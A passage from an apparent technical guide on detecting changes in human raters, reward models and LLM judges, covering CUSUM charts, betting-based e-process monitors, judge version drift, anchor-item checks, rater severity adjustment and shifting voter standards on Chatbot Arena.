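A less careful panel would have a similar effect. If the panel made no mistakes before the switch and afterwards gave the wrong verdict at random on one pair in twelve, $b$ would fall from 1.00 to roughly 0.78 with no change in the raters. A team should therefore check the panel's verdicts on its own anchor items before blaming the vendor.

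All these thresholds are also valid only if the team runs the test once. Repeating the test every week as new data arrive makes a false detection more likely.

### When no statistic passes

A result below the threshold doesn't show that the link is stable. Hansen examined how strongly US output growth in one year carried over to the next. The estimated coefficient was −0.12 before 1930, 0.60 from 1930 to 1947 and 0.05 after that, but Nyblom's test did not detect a change. In simulations where this coefficient varied, the test detected the variation only 30% of the time, even with a 10% false-alarm rate.

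A company that wants evidence of stability should decide in advance how large a fall in $b$ it could tolerate. If the limit is 0.15, the whole confidence interval for the fall has to lie below 0.15. In the vendor example the clustered interval reaches 0.63, so the company can't conclude that a break occurred or rule one out.

Collecting more ratings from the same 20 people on each side would barely narrow that interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from which people the vendors supplied. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.22 at a known date, the company would need about 14,000 comparisons in each period if each rater made 100, or about 3,400 if each made ten.

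## Monitoring reward models and LLM judges as data arrive

A company that wants to catch a break soon after it happens has to keep checking its data, but the usual thresholds are designed for a single check. Suppose an expert panel judges about 110 comparisons a month, and the raters have so far disagreed with the panel on 27% of them. The company fears a rise to 32%. If it reran an ordinary 5% test whenever new verdicts arrived and raised an alarm at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm would be far above 5%.

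### Why repeated testing raises false alarms

A test statistic moves up and down by chance as data accumulate. A 5% threshold limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the team checks the statistic once, at a time chosen in advance. If the team keeps checking and raises an alarm whenever the statistic crosses that threshold, the chance of a false alarm is higher.

In 1974, the statistician Klim McPherson calculated how much repeated testing of accumulating data raises the false-positive rate in medical trials. Ten tests raise it from 5% to nearly 20%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. Ten tests on separate data would raise it to 40%, but the increase is smaller in a trial because each test reuses most of the data from the last one. McPherson found that a threshold of 1.07% at each test would restore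 the overall rate to 5%, but only if the team had decided in advance to test ten times.

*Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper about website experiments, points out that checking a p-value with no limit on the number of looks, and stopping the first time it falls below the threshold, has a false-positive rate of 100%. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated people choosing at random between two options and tested for a preference after every ten respondents, from 100 up to 2,500. Ordinary tests produced far too many false positives, while a method designed for continuous checking kept the rate below 5%.

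### CUSUM

The British statistician E. S. Page published a remedy for factory inspectors in 1954. It is called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, and the version for yes-or-no data keeps a single running score:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + d_t - k)$$

Here $d_t$ is 1 if the rater and the panel disagree on comparison $t$ and 0 if they agree. The same formula works for disagreements between the panel and a reward model or an LLM judge. The constant $k$ lies between the normal disagreement rate and the higher rate we want to detect, so $S$ tends to fall while nothing has changed and to rise after a break. $S$ can't go below zero, so a long period with few disagreements doesn't push it so low that it would hide a later problem.

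Ross, Tasoulis and Adams (2012), in *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown*, give the best value of $k$ for a normal rate $p_0$ and a feared rate $p_1$:

$$k = \frac{\ln\frac{1-p_0}{1-p_1}}{\ln\frac{p_1(1-p_0)}{p_0(1-p_1)}}$$

With disagreement rates of 27% and 32%, $k$ is about 0.295. Each disagreement adds 0.705 to $S$, and each agreement subtracts 0.295. $S$ therefore falls by an average of 0.025 per comparison when the rate is 27%, and rises by 0.025 when it is 32%.

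The company raises an alarm when $S$ reaches a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer wait:

| Threshold | Comparisons to detect a rise to 32% | Comparisons between false alarms | At 110 comparisons a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 260 | 1,500 | Detection in 2 months, a false alarm every 14 months |
| 15 | 450 | 6,300 | Detection in 4 months, a false alarm every 5 years |
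| 20 | 650 | 23,000 | Detection in 6 months, a false alarm every 17 years |

These are averages based on David Siegmund's approximation, adjusted slightly here for yes-or-no data. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) also uses Siegmund's approximation. The averages assume that $S$ is zero when the break happens, but it is usually a little higher, which cuts the 650 to about 570.

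With a threshold of 20, the chance of a false alarm in the first year is about 5%, the same as for a single test at the end of the year. But the CUSUM detects a five-point rise after about six months on average. A team that can investigate one false alarm a year might prefer a threshold of 10. A product with 1,000 checked comparisons a day would have a false alarm every 23 days even at 20, so it needs a higher threshold.

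The chart is tuned to one size of change. At a threshold of 20, it would detect a rise to 37% after about 250 comparisons, but it would need about 2,900 to detect a rise to only 29%, because 29% is still below $k$.

A wrong estimate of the normal rate causes problems for the same reason. If the company estimated 27% but the true rate had always been 29%, it would get a false alarm every 2,900 comparisons instead of every 23,000. Even an estimate from 1,300 comparisons has a standard error of 1.2 points. In one of Ross and colleagues' simulations, a CUSUM with the right settings caught a rise from 30% to 40% after 66 observations. When they set both rates 10 points too high, it took 487 observations.

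Ross and colleagues propose a method that learns the normal rate from the data as they arrive. After each observation, it applies Fisher's exact test, a standard comparison of two proportions, to every possible split of the data into earlier and later observations. Its threshold accounts for these repeated tests. With 300 observations before the rise from 30% to 40%, the method took 90 more to raise an alarm, compared with 224 when there were only 50 before the rise. A company that has just started collecting panel verdicts can therefore expect slow detection in the first few months, whichever method it uses.

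A CUSUM also assumes that comparisons are independent. Suppose they arrive in blocks of 100 from one rater at a time, and raters' disagreement rates have a standard deviation of 5 points. By a rough calculation, false alarms would then be six to ten times as frequent, because one unusual rater can push $S$ up for a whole block. Mixing the raters' comparisons before they go into the chart removes much of this problem but adds a short delay.

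### Betting that something has changed

An e-process tests for a change through a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The company starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and bets all of it on each comparison. Each result multiplies the money by the result's probability at the feared disagreement rate, 0.32, divided by its probability at the normal rate, 0.27. A disagreement therefore multiplies the money by 0.32/0.27, about 1.185, and an agreement by 0.68/0.73, about 0.932.

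If the disagreement rate is still 27%, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is

$$0.27 \times \frac{0.32}{0.27} + 0.73 \times \frac{0.68}{0.73} = 1$$

In a fair game, nobody can expect to end with more than they started with, whenever they choose to stop. If a gambler had more than a 5% chance of turning 1 unit into 20, they could stop on reaching 20 and make a profit on average. Jean Ville proved the general result in 1939. For a bet that is fair or worse when nothing has changed,

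$$P(\text{the money ever reaches } 1/\alpha) \le \alpha$$

The company can therefore check after every comparison, for as long as it likes, and raise an alarm if the money reaches 20. If nothing has changed, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most 5%.

Here are both methods on the same six comparisons:

| Comparison | Rater and panel | CUSUM score | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disagree | 0.705 | 1.185 |
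| 2 | Agree | 0.410 | 1.104 |
| 3 | Agree | 0.115 | 1.028 |
| 4 | Agree | 0 | 0.958 |
| 5 | Disagree | 0.705 | 1.135 |
| 6 | Disagree | 1.410 | 1.346 |

If the rate is 32% from the start, the money reaches 20 after about 500 comparisons on average. A late change takes much longer to detect because the money shrinks while the rate is normal. After 1,000 comparisons at the normal rate, it has typically fallen to about 0.003, and reaching 20 from there takes nearly 1,500 more.

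A company that expects to monitor for years can avoid this by starting new bets along the way. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, stake one new unit at every comparison and add up the money from all the bets. If nothing has changed, the expected total equals the number of units staked, so a false alarm at a total of 5,000 takes at least 5,000 comparisons on average. The drawback of restarting is that a false alarm will come eventually, whereas Ville's limit on false alarms covers all future time.

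CUSUM is also a bet of this kind. It keeps only the most successful of the bets, which is equivalent to starting again with 1 unit whenever the money would fall below 1. A CUSUM score of 20 corresponds to about 124 units, so the general theory gives a guarantee of an average of at least 124 comparisons between false alarms. This is far fewer than the 23,000 calculated earlier, but that figure assumes independent comparisons and a steady disagreement rate of 27%, while the guarantee requires only that the chance of a disagreement, given everything that has happened so far, never exceeds 27% before the break.

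A company could split its stake evenly between two feared rates, such as 29% and 37%, and the combined bet would still be fair. The method also works on data that aren't yes-or-no. Shin and colleagues applied it to the Cleveland Cavaliers' winning or losing margin in each basketball game, assuming only that no margin exceeded 80 points. It detected the team's improvement in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned.

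A bettor can change what they bet on, as long as they place each bet before seeing the result. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) had algorithms study the text or images so far, guess what had changed, and bet on that guess. At the same false-alarm rate, this found changes faster than fixed measures on three real datasets. They defined normal behaviour from a sample of earlier data, and as few as 30 items were enough to control false alarms in their tests. This could help a team that can't predict what its next problem will look like. But a monitor that looks for any change in the text will also react when users start asking about something new, which doesn't necessarily mean the reward model or judge has stopped tracking its target.

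### How much a new version changes an LLM judge

If an LLM judge starts to disagree with the panel more often, the judge may have changed. Companies often use judges hosted by another company, whose updates can alter the scores without any action by the customer.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured how large such changes can be. Twelve models from four providers each scored 977 Brazilian school essays three times, on the 0–1,000 scale of the country's national secondary-school exam. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data.

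The judges differed widely in severity. The most lenient averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the harshest averaged 189 points below them. On the English essays, the judges' averages spanned 15–33% of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%.

The panel included five pairs of older and newer models, and the average score shifted in all five by more than chance could explain:

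| Change of version | Shift in average score | Agreement with human scores | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.32 to 0.36 | 0.51 to 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.36 to 0.25 | 0.51 to 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.36 to 0.35 | 0.55 to 0.56 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.18 to 0.33 | 0.47 to 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.38 to 0.38 | 0.50 to 0.53 |

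The agreement measure here is weighted kappa, which falls when two sets of scores differ in level or in how they rank essays. The shifts had no consistent direction, even within one model family. Claude Sonnet became more lenient in one update and much harsher in the next. A team monitoring only the correlation would have seen a slight improvement while the average score fell by 133 points.

All the models ran on one hosting platform, so the study can't separate changes in a model from changes in the software that serves it. The move from Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 is also a change of generation rather than a routine update. The customer's scores change either way, but other providers' updates could have smaller or larger effects.

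One of Sunkavalli's two failed predictions was that correcting for severity would change which judges ranked best by agreement with humans. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places, but the largest swap involved a difference of 0.029 in kappa, and chance could produce differences of up to 0.107. The result is weak evidence that severity never matters for choosing a judge, because the test could only have detected large reversals.

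The other prediction was that updates would cause "silent drift", in which severity changes while agreement with humans stays the same. Agreement clearly changed in four of the five pairs, and the result for the Llama models was inconclusive. An agreement monitor can therefore catch some updates, but it needs more essays. It had a 77% chance of detecting the 133-point fall with 20 essays and a 93% chance with 50. It also wouldn't show whether the judge had become harsher or more lenient.

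Comparing the scores directly works better. Sunkavalli tested whether the average difference between the old and new versions' scores on the same essays was zero. With 20 essays, this test had at least an 86% chance of detecting four of the five shifts. The 19-point shift needed about 100 essays. Small samples are enough because these shifts were large and a model repeats its own scores fairly closely, whereas people often contradict themselves. The calculation resampled existing scores, so nobody has yet tested the monitor on an unannounced update.

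This test doesn't need human labels, but it needs the old version's scores. Sunkavalli's provider withdrew access to Claude Sonnet 4 in the middle of the study, and a team that had not already stored that model's scores could not have made the comparison. Repeating the test also makes a false alarm more likely. A team that ran it every week on a different set of 20 essays would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

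### Separating a changed judge from a worse product

When a product's average score falls, either the product has become worse or the judge has become harsher. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) combines two betting monitors to distinguish the two cases.

The main monitor checks whether the quality of the product's outputs has fallen. A cheap LLM judge scores every output, and a stronger, more expensive judge scores a random 30%. The monitor runs a separate betting test for each combination of topic and criterion, such as helpfulness in creative writing, because a single test on the overall average would miss a problem confined to one topic.

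The second monitor tracks the strong judge. Before monitoring starts, the team sets aside 200 anchor items with human ratings. After every fifth output, the current judge rescores one of these items. The monitor bets that the gap between the judge's score and the human rating has risen or fallen since the start. A change in the product can't affect this gap, because the items and their human ratings stay fixed.

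The two monitors together give one of three verdicts:

- **No change:** neither monitor raises an alarm.
- **The judge changed:** the anchor monitor raises an alarm, either before the main monitor or within a fixed waiting period after it.
- **The product changed:** the main monitor raises an alarm, and the anchor monitor stays quiet until the waiting period is over.

The waiting period is needed because a harsher judge also lowers the product's scores, so the main monitor may raise an alarm first. In Li's set-up, if only the product has changed, the chance of wrongly blaming the judge is at most 10%, however long the wait.

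Li tested this on streams of 1,200 outputs in which something changed after the 300th. The outputs came from two public datasets, one of chatbot responses and one of summaries. To imitate an update, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored most qualities slightly higher. To imitate a change of instructions, Li kept the same model but told it to be stricter. With a waiting period of 300 outputs, the results for the stricter instructions were:

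| What changed | Verdict "judge", chatbot responses | Verdict "judge", summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's instructions | 57 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Judge's instructions and the product | 53 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

Li counts all of these verdicts as correct, which gives 110 of 120 for chatbot responses. In half of those runs the product had also become worse, but the rule has no verdict that covers both the judge and the product, so a team that got the verdict "judge" would still have to check the product. With a waiting period of only 50 outputs, the total fell to 91 of 120.

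The monitor detected the new model version in 60 of 60 runs on chatbot responses and 50 of 60 on summaries. Two of the 60 chatbot detections were probably false alarms from before the change, because Li's comparison with other methods gives a detection rate of 97%. The version change was also an easy test of the verdict. The new judge was more lenient and the main monitor reacts only to falling scores, so there was little risk of wrongly attributing the change to the product.

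These results depend on having enough anchor items and scoring them often. With 50 anchors and one scored after every 20th output, the monitor detected the new version in only 4 of 60 runs. In another test, on chatbot responses, Li lowered the judge's scores by a quarter of the scale. With the sparse anchors, the main monitor raised an alarm long before the anchor monitor, and the rule wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60 runs.

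Detecting a worse product was harder. When only the product changed, Li's method correctly attributed the change to the product in 41 of 60 runs on chatbot responses and 56 of 60 on summaries. It missed the change in most of the other runs, and wrongly attributed it to the judge in two runs on each dataset.

Li also tried what the paper describes as standard industry practice, which is to run an ordinary 5% test on a rolling window of recent anchor scores and repeat it at every new score. This raised a false alarm in 75% of the chatbot streams and 67% of the summary streams where nothing changed, compared with 3% for Li's own monitor. Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, also had few false alarms, but it detected the new model version in only 8% of runs on chatbot responses. Its settings may be partly responsible, since such charts are slow to detect changes smaller than the one they are tuned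 for.

The full method cost about two thirds as much as having the strong judge score everything. In these tests, the change came after only 60 anchor scores. The monitor sets the size of its bets from its whole history, so after a quiet year it might take much longer to start making large bets and detect a change. It also pools the anchors from all topics, so it could miss a judge that had changed only on programming questions.

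After a verdict against the judge, the team can't trust the main monitor until it has recalibrated the judge. Xie (2026) similarly writes in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that after an alarm on any deployed model, a team may have to suspend its old calibration and rebuild it on new data.

### What frozen human labels miss

Li's anchor monitor can't detect a change in what people prefer. It compares the current judge with people's past ratings, so if preferences change but the judge doesn't, the gap stays the same.

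Suppose a company wants its LLM judge to follow the preferences of its current users. In January it collects labels for 200 pairs, each with a direct answer and a cautious one, and 60% of users prefer the direct answer in every pair. The company stores the majority verdicts, all of which match the judge's. By June the audience has changed, and 60% of users prefer the cautious answer in every pair. The judge hasn't changed and still matches every stored verdict, so a monitor that compares the two doesn't raise an alert, even though the judge now picks the less popular answer in all 200 pairs.

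Pinning the judge (fixing its exact version and instructions) doesn't help with this. Like a frozen reward model, a pinned judge keeps applying the old rater pool's standard, so it becomes steadily more out of date if the target is current users' preferences.

The monitor can also raise an alarm when the judge improves. If the company noticed the change in its audience and adjusted the judge to prefer cautious answers, the gap between the judge and the January labels would grow, and the monitor would correctly report that the judge had changed. But a team that responded by restoring the old judge would undo the improvement.

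Li recognises that the frozen labels can go out of date and recommends collecting new ones periodically, but doesn't say how often. To detect a change in people's judgement, current raters, or a reference panel if its judgement is the target, have to label the same anchors without seeing the old labels. An LLM can't replace them, because its labels would be evidence about its own judgement rather than theirs.

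The company can then run a CUSUM on the fresh labels, with $d_t = 1$ when a fresh label differs from the old one. If two people from the old pool disagree on 27% of pairs, the earlier figures apply, and the chart would detect a rise in disagreement to 32% after about 650 fresh labels. At 50 cents each, those labels would cost $325. Collecting them at 110 a month would take half a year, so after a planned change of vendor the company should collect them all at once and use a test for a change at a known date.

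Fresh labels matter even more for a frozen reward model, because rescoring the anchors reveals nothing until someone retrains the model. Fresh labels on the old anchors test whether the raters have changed, and panel verdicts on the policy's latest outputs can reveal overoptimisation.

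## Finding out whether the system, the pool or the standard changed

When a product's average rating falls, its answers may have become worse, different people may be rating them, or the same people may have become harder to please. A team can investigate in this order:

1. Did the outputs or prompts change? The release log shows new versions of the product, and request data show whether users now ask for harder things. If an LLM judge gives the scores, its version needs checking too. Current raters can then score a sample of old outputs. If these ratings match the old ones, the cause is probably in the new outputs or prompts.
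2. Did different people rate? Rater IDs show who joined and who left, and items that several people rated show how severe each of them is.
3. Did the same people judge differently? Answering this takes people who rated in both periods, and preferably items that they rated twice.

This order saves work because a team that keeps logs and rater IDs can check them the same day, but may have to collect new data to get repeated ratings. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) notes that the same person rarely rates the same output twice in widely used preference datasets.

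More than one of these changes can happen at once, and they can cancel each other, so a steady average doesn't rule them out.

### Separating a stricter reviewer from a worse product

If each rater has a fixed severity, the change in the average rating between two batches is

$$\Delta \bar{y} = \Delta\theta + \sum_r \Delta s_r\,\gamma_r + \text{noise}$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the batch average, $\theta$ is the quality of the outputs, and $s_r$ is the share of the batch that rater $r$ scored. Rater $r$'s severity, $\gamma_r$, is measured relative to a reference rater and is negative if $r$ scores lower than the reference. The sum is the earlier calculation for demographic groups, applied to individual raters.

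Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, applied this formula to an AI agent that conducts job interviews by video for micro1, a recruitment company. Reviewers watched 2,611 recordings from March to August 2026 and scored them on a nine-part checklist. Reviewer A scored part of every batch and worked alone until 21 May, when reviewer B joined and began scoring about half of each batch. On the same batches, B's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's. B's arrival therefore changed the average by about

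$$0.5 \times (-0.79) \approx -0.40$$

standard deviations. After adjustment for the reviewers, the agent's score rose by 0.53 over the whole period, so the new reviewer hid about three quarters of the improvement. The raw average rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month, compared with 0.102 after the adjustment. A manager who looked only at the raw figures would have concluded that five months of engineering had achieved nothing.

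The two effects can be separated because A and B scored recordings from the same batches. Within a batch, the recordings each reviewer scored have the same average quality, apart from chance, so the gap between the reviewers' average scores measures the difference in severity. A's scores also rose by 0.124 standard deviations a month, which shows the change in quality without adjustment.

Suppose B had replaced A completely on 21 May. By August the average would have changed by

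$$0.53 - 0.79 = -0.26$$

standard deviations. The company would have seen only the −0.26. A worse agent and an equally strict new reviewer would have produced the same figure, and more ratings from B would not have helped to tell the cases apart. The company could still have asked B to score some of the recordings that A had already scored.

The company can compare reviewers A and C even if they never overlapped, as long as A rated alongside B and B later rated alongside C, although the errors from the two comparisons add up. Each reviewer also has to get a similar mix of recordings. If B had received the most difficult interviews, part of the 0.79 would reflect the difficulty of the interviews rather than B's severity.

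A single severity figure per person is a simplification, because severity varies by checklist item. B scored the agent's response delays 1.40 standard deviations lower than A did, but the structure of its conversations only 0.13 lower. B reported critical failures less often than A, in 2.0% of recordings rather than 5.0%. The reviewers disagreed most on items that required a judgment of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and agreed on events such as frozen video.

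The gap between A and B also varied between batches, from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations, more than chance would explain. With B scoring half of each batch, this variation could change the correction by almost 0.2 standard deviations. That matters little for a five-month trend, but it is about as large as the biggest change Zhang and Esposito measured around any release of the agent.

Some of the adjusted improvement may not come from the agent either. Interviews for software jobs rose from 17% to 27% of the total between March and May, and the recordings don't include the job or candidate information needed to correct for this. The adjusted score would also have risen if A and B had become more lenient at the same rate. Interview-related support tickets fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues, which fits a real improvement, although candidates may also have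 become less inclined to complain. Both reviewers could have rescored some March recordings in August to test for a shared change in their standards.

### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

Visitors to Chatbot Arena seem to have changed their standards together in this way. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Visitors could vote for one of two anonymous models, call a tie or vote "both are bad". Chen and colleagues kept only pairs in which neither model should have changed, because each was either a dated version that its developer had frozen or a model with published weights.

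For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The share rose between those periods in all fourteen pairs, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

They then tested other explanations, always comparing votes on the same pair of models:

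| Votes compared | Rise in "both are bad", points a month | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All votes | 1.71 | 0.18 |
| All votes, adjusted for language, topic tags, difficulty and length of conversation | 1.57 | 0.15 |
| Easy, single-question prompts in English | 1.30 | 0.17 |
| Votes between one change to the website and the next | 1.03 | 0.31 |
| The same voter over time | 1.90 | 0.13 |
| The same voter on the same pair | 2.30 | 0.68 |
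| Each voter's first recorded vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 | 0.13 |

The rise was about as large when each voter was compared with their own earlier votes, so it did not come only from new people joining. People who joined later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. A company that hires new raters to get back an earlier, more lenient standard may therefore find that they apply the stricter one too.

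Across the whole site, the share of "both are bad" votes barely changed, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024. Over that period, the models improved enough that a typical one from the last month would be expected to score 78% against a typical one from the first. As with the interviewing agent, better outputs and stricter judgments nearly cancelled out.

In 2024, "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. Over the same months and on the same pairs of models, voters who picked a winner kept choosing the stronger model about as often. The trend was 0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13.

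A simple model explains the difference. Suppose a voter thinks the two answers have quality $q_A$ and $q_B$ and accepts nothing below a threshold $r$. The voter rejects both if

$$\max(q_A, q_B) < r$$

and otherwise picks the better one. Raising $r$ produces more rejections but doesn't change which answer is better. It does change which pairs still get a winner, so the stronger model's share stays the same only if the pairs that drop out resemble those that remain.

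Chen and colleagues also tested whether other models' results could predict each model's trend, using 18 frozen models with at least 10,000 votes each over at least four months. For each model, they estimated the month-by-month change in "both are bad" votes from pairs that did not include it, then subtracted this from the model's own results. The subtraction cut the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19, and the number of models that appeared to be getting significantly worse from 17 to three.

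This shows that the models shared most of the trend, but voters may not have caused it. Harder prompts or a new page layout could also affect every model at once, and the subtraction would remove those effects too.

### How much of the Arena trend comes from the voters

Changes in the prompts are the hardest alternative to rule out. The public log contains labels for each prompt but not its text, so nobody can use it to compare votes on identical questions. Adjusting for the labels reduced the trend only slightly, but the labels explain only about 2% of the variation in votes on the same pair. Chen and colleagues calculate that prompts would have to explain about 23% of that variation to account for the whole trend, assuming that the prompts' unrecorded features changed in step with the recorded ones. Among prompts that the log marks as recurring often, the rise was 1.61 points a month with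 a standard error of 0.96, so it could be zero.

The site identifies voters by network address. Several people in an office can share one address, and someone who votes at home and at work can have two. If an enthusiastic early user was replaced by more critical colleagues at the same address, one voter would appear to have become harsher. Some of the "newcomers" may also be experienced voters with a new address. Only 6% of voter identifiers appeared over at least a month, though they supplied 29% of the votes. The comparison of the same voter on the same pair uses even fewer votes, 11,642.

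The evidence that choices between models stayed stable covers only 2024. During the first months of the study, the stronger model's share of wins fell as much as 9.4 points below its May 2023 level, and from December 2023 it stayed 4 to 6 points below. Those months had few votes and a small set of early models, so the fall may be weak evidence about voters in general. But voters would also produce such a fall if they had become less attentive or worse at telling good answers from bad ones. The 2024 average could also hide opposite changes in individual pairs.

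Even a fixed model can give different answers if its host changes the hidden instructions or the length limit. Chen and colleagues checked 40 models for this and found stable answer lengths in only eight. For pairs of those eight models, "both are bad" votes still rose by 1.16 points a month. Such votes also jumped by almost 9 points in the final week, when traffic to the site surged, and leaving that week out reduces the overall trend to 1.56 points a month.

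These checks make it likely that voters became harsher, but the rate is less certain than the standard error of 0.18 suggests. It is also unclear whether voters raised their threshold or looked more closely and noticed more faults. The average quality of models on the site rose almost perfectly in step with time, so the data can't show whether better models caused the change. Seeing a strong model in one comparison did not make people harsher in the next, so any such effect must build up slowly.

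### Why comparisons are safer but can still change

Rising standards affect absolute ratings more than comparisons. In the equation for a break, a general rise in standards changes $a$, which cancels out when a rater compares two outputs. Suppose a company withdraws a model when users reject both answers in more than 20% of comparisons. At the Arena rate, an unchanged model that starts at 17.1% would exceed 20% in less than two months.

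A change in taste doesn't cancel out, because it affects some outputs more than others. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 votes between pairs of models on Compar:IA, a chatbot comparison site run by the French government. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11.0% higher odds of winning, after allowing for the model, length, other formatting and language. The equivalent increase for variety of vocabulary was 16.8%.

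Adjusting for all these features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. If presentation itself influenced the votes and users stopped caring about it, the ranking could change by a similar amount without any change in the models. But the study is observational, and clear formatting may accompany better answers. It also combines votes from different dates, so it doesn't show whether tastes changed.

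Zheng (2026), in *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, looked for a change in taste among reviewers for ICLR, a machine learning conference. The data include 124,615 human reviews of submissions to the 2018 to 2025 conferences. Another team had also used a language model to review papers from all eight years, with the same instructions and over three months in 2025. Zheng treated this model as a frozen rater. If a change in the papers affects both kinds of review similarly, the frozen rater's scores will reflect it, and any remaining difference must come from the human reviewers. Li's anchor monitor does the reverse, checking a changing judge against frozen human ratings.

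Zheng measured how reviewers responded to long words other than technical terms in a paper's abstract. Scores were standardised within each year, which removes any general change in severity:

| Effect on score of one standard deviation more long words | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | +0.142 | −0.015 |
| Frozen language model | +0.080 | +0.082 |

Human reviewers had apparently stopped rewarding such words, while the model still did. Zheng repeated the analysis with 40 random word lists, and none produced as large a difference in trend. The human reviewers continued to reward varied sentence lengths, so they had not become indifferent to style. Zheng suggests that elaborate wording became a weaker sign of effort once language models could produce it easily.

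The timing fits that explanation only loosely, because the human effect had already fallen to 0.018 in 2020 and recovered to 0.080 in 2022 before dropping again. The comparison also assumes that changes in the papers affected the people and the model similarly. The random word lists support that assumption but don't prove it.

Zheng did not follow individual reviewers. Submissions rose more than twelvefold, so many of the 2025 reviewers were probably new. A frozen rater can help show whether the papers or the reviewing changed, but it can't show whether a change in reviewing came from new reviewers or from existing ones who changed their minds.

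### When the same person gives a different answer

A rater who gives a different rating the second time may have adopted a new standard or may just be inconsistent. The direction of the changes helps show which, because a new standard should move most labels the same way, while random inconsistency should move about as many up as down.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* included 80 hidden repeats for each annotator. The annotator whose rate of "annoying" labels had jumped between batches gave the same label on 67 of them. Two labels changed to "annoying" and none changed away from it. This fits a lower tolerance for annoying phrases, but two changes could easily be chance. Significance at the 5% level would require at least six changes, all in the same direction.

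Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed responses from 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of these appeared twice in every session, in random order and sometimes with the patients' sides swapped.

When people compared the same two patients repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time on average. They were less consistent when each patient had several advantages over the other. If someone departs from their usual answer at random 20% of the time, two of their answers will differ 32% of the time. That happens to match the rate at which people changed their choice between chatbot responses after three days.

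Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session, to estimate how heavily the person weighed factors such as life expectancy and time on the waiting list. For 153 people, both the answers and the estimated weights were relatively unstable. A neural network trained on each person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the 147 most stable people. In three of four tests, its predictions for the unstable group also got significantly worse the more questions had passed since training.

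The more stable people also changed, basing their choices on fewer factors in later sessions. They may have been tired or have worked out what mattered most to them. A developer would probably want to ignore the effects of tiredness but follow a considered change of mind. Keswani and colleagues argue that researchers can't tell the two apart from choices alone, so they also need to ask people for their reasons.

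The participants were members of the public making hypothetical medical decisions, and two weeks is a short time for values to change. Ratings of ordinary chatbot answers may behave differently. A team can still use the same design, with repeated items within a session to measure ordinary inconsistency. Any extra disagreement between sessions is evidence of a longer-lasting change.

Working conditions might also change raters' judgments. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that people under prolonged work stress, for example from reading a lot of distressing material, come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. The evidence of strain comes mainly from people who moderate harmful content, and no one has yet tested whether it affects how raters compare chatbot answers.

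Their calculation shows how such an effect could enter a reward model. If stress raises the chance of choosing the more supportive answer by 15 percentage points, and 20% of labels come from stressed raters, the overall preference shifts by

$$0.20 \times 0.15 = 0.03$$

A pair that would have split 50–50 now splits 53–47, which gives the supportive answer a margin of about 0.12. This margin is small for one pair, but it could recur across every conversation about grief or loneliness, and training the language model on these scores could amplify it.

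Overlapping raters would not reveal this shift if they all worked under the same conditions, because their standards would change together. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest checking whether preferences change during a work session, or after raters have seen more distressing prompts than usual. Stable preferences would weaken the hypothesis, while a shift would support it only if it remained after controlling for changes in topic, model version and instructions. The most direct test would compare raters' preferences with how much distressing material each has read, but only developers and labelling vendors have those records.

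## Correcting the scores and retraining the model

A team that knows why its ratings changed still has to decide whether to adjust the new ratings to match the old ones. Suppose a chatbot's ratings used to come from 40 contractors and now come from its users, who prefer more cautious answers. If the team wants to serve those users, the new ratings are the better measure, and adjusting them would bring back an old error. If it wants to measure correctness, it should keep whichever standard agrees better with verified answers.

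Many changes affect both what raters prefer and how carefully they rate. The new users may prefer cautious answers and also click without reading to the end. The company would want to keep the preference and remove the effect of the carelessness, but forcing the new average to equal the old one removes both.

### Weighting the raters

If the mix of raters changed but each group judges as before, the team can reweight the ratings. Post-stratification gives every rater in group $s$ the weight

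$$w_s = \frac{P_s}{S_s}$$

where $P_s$ is the group's share of the target population and $S_s$ is its share of the rater pool.

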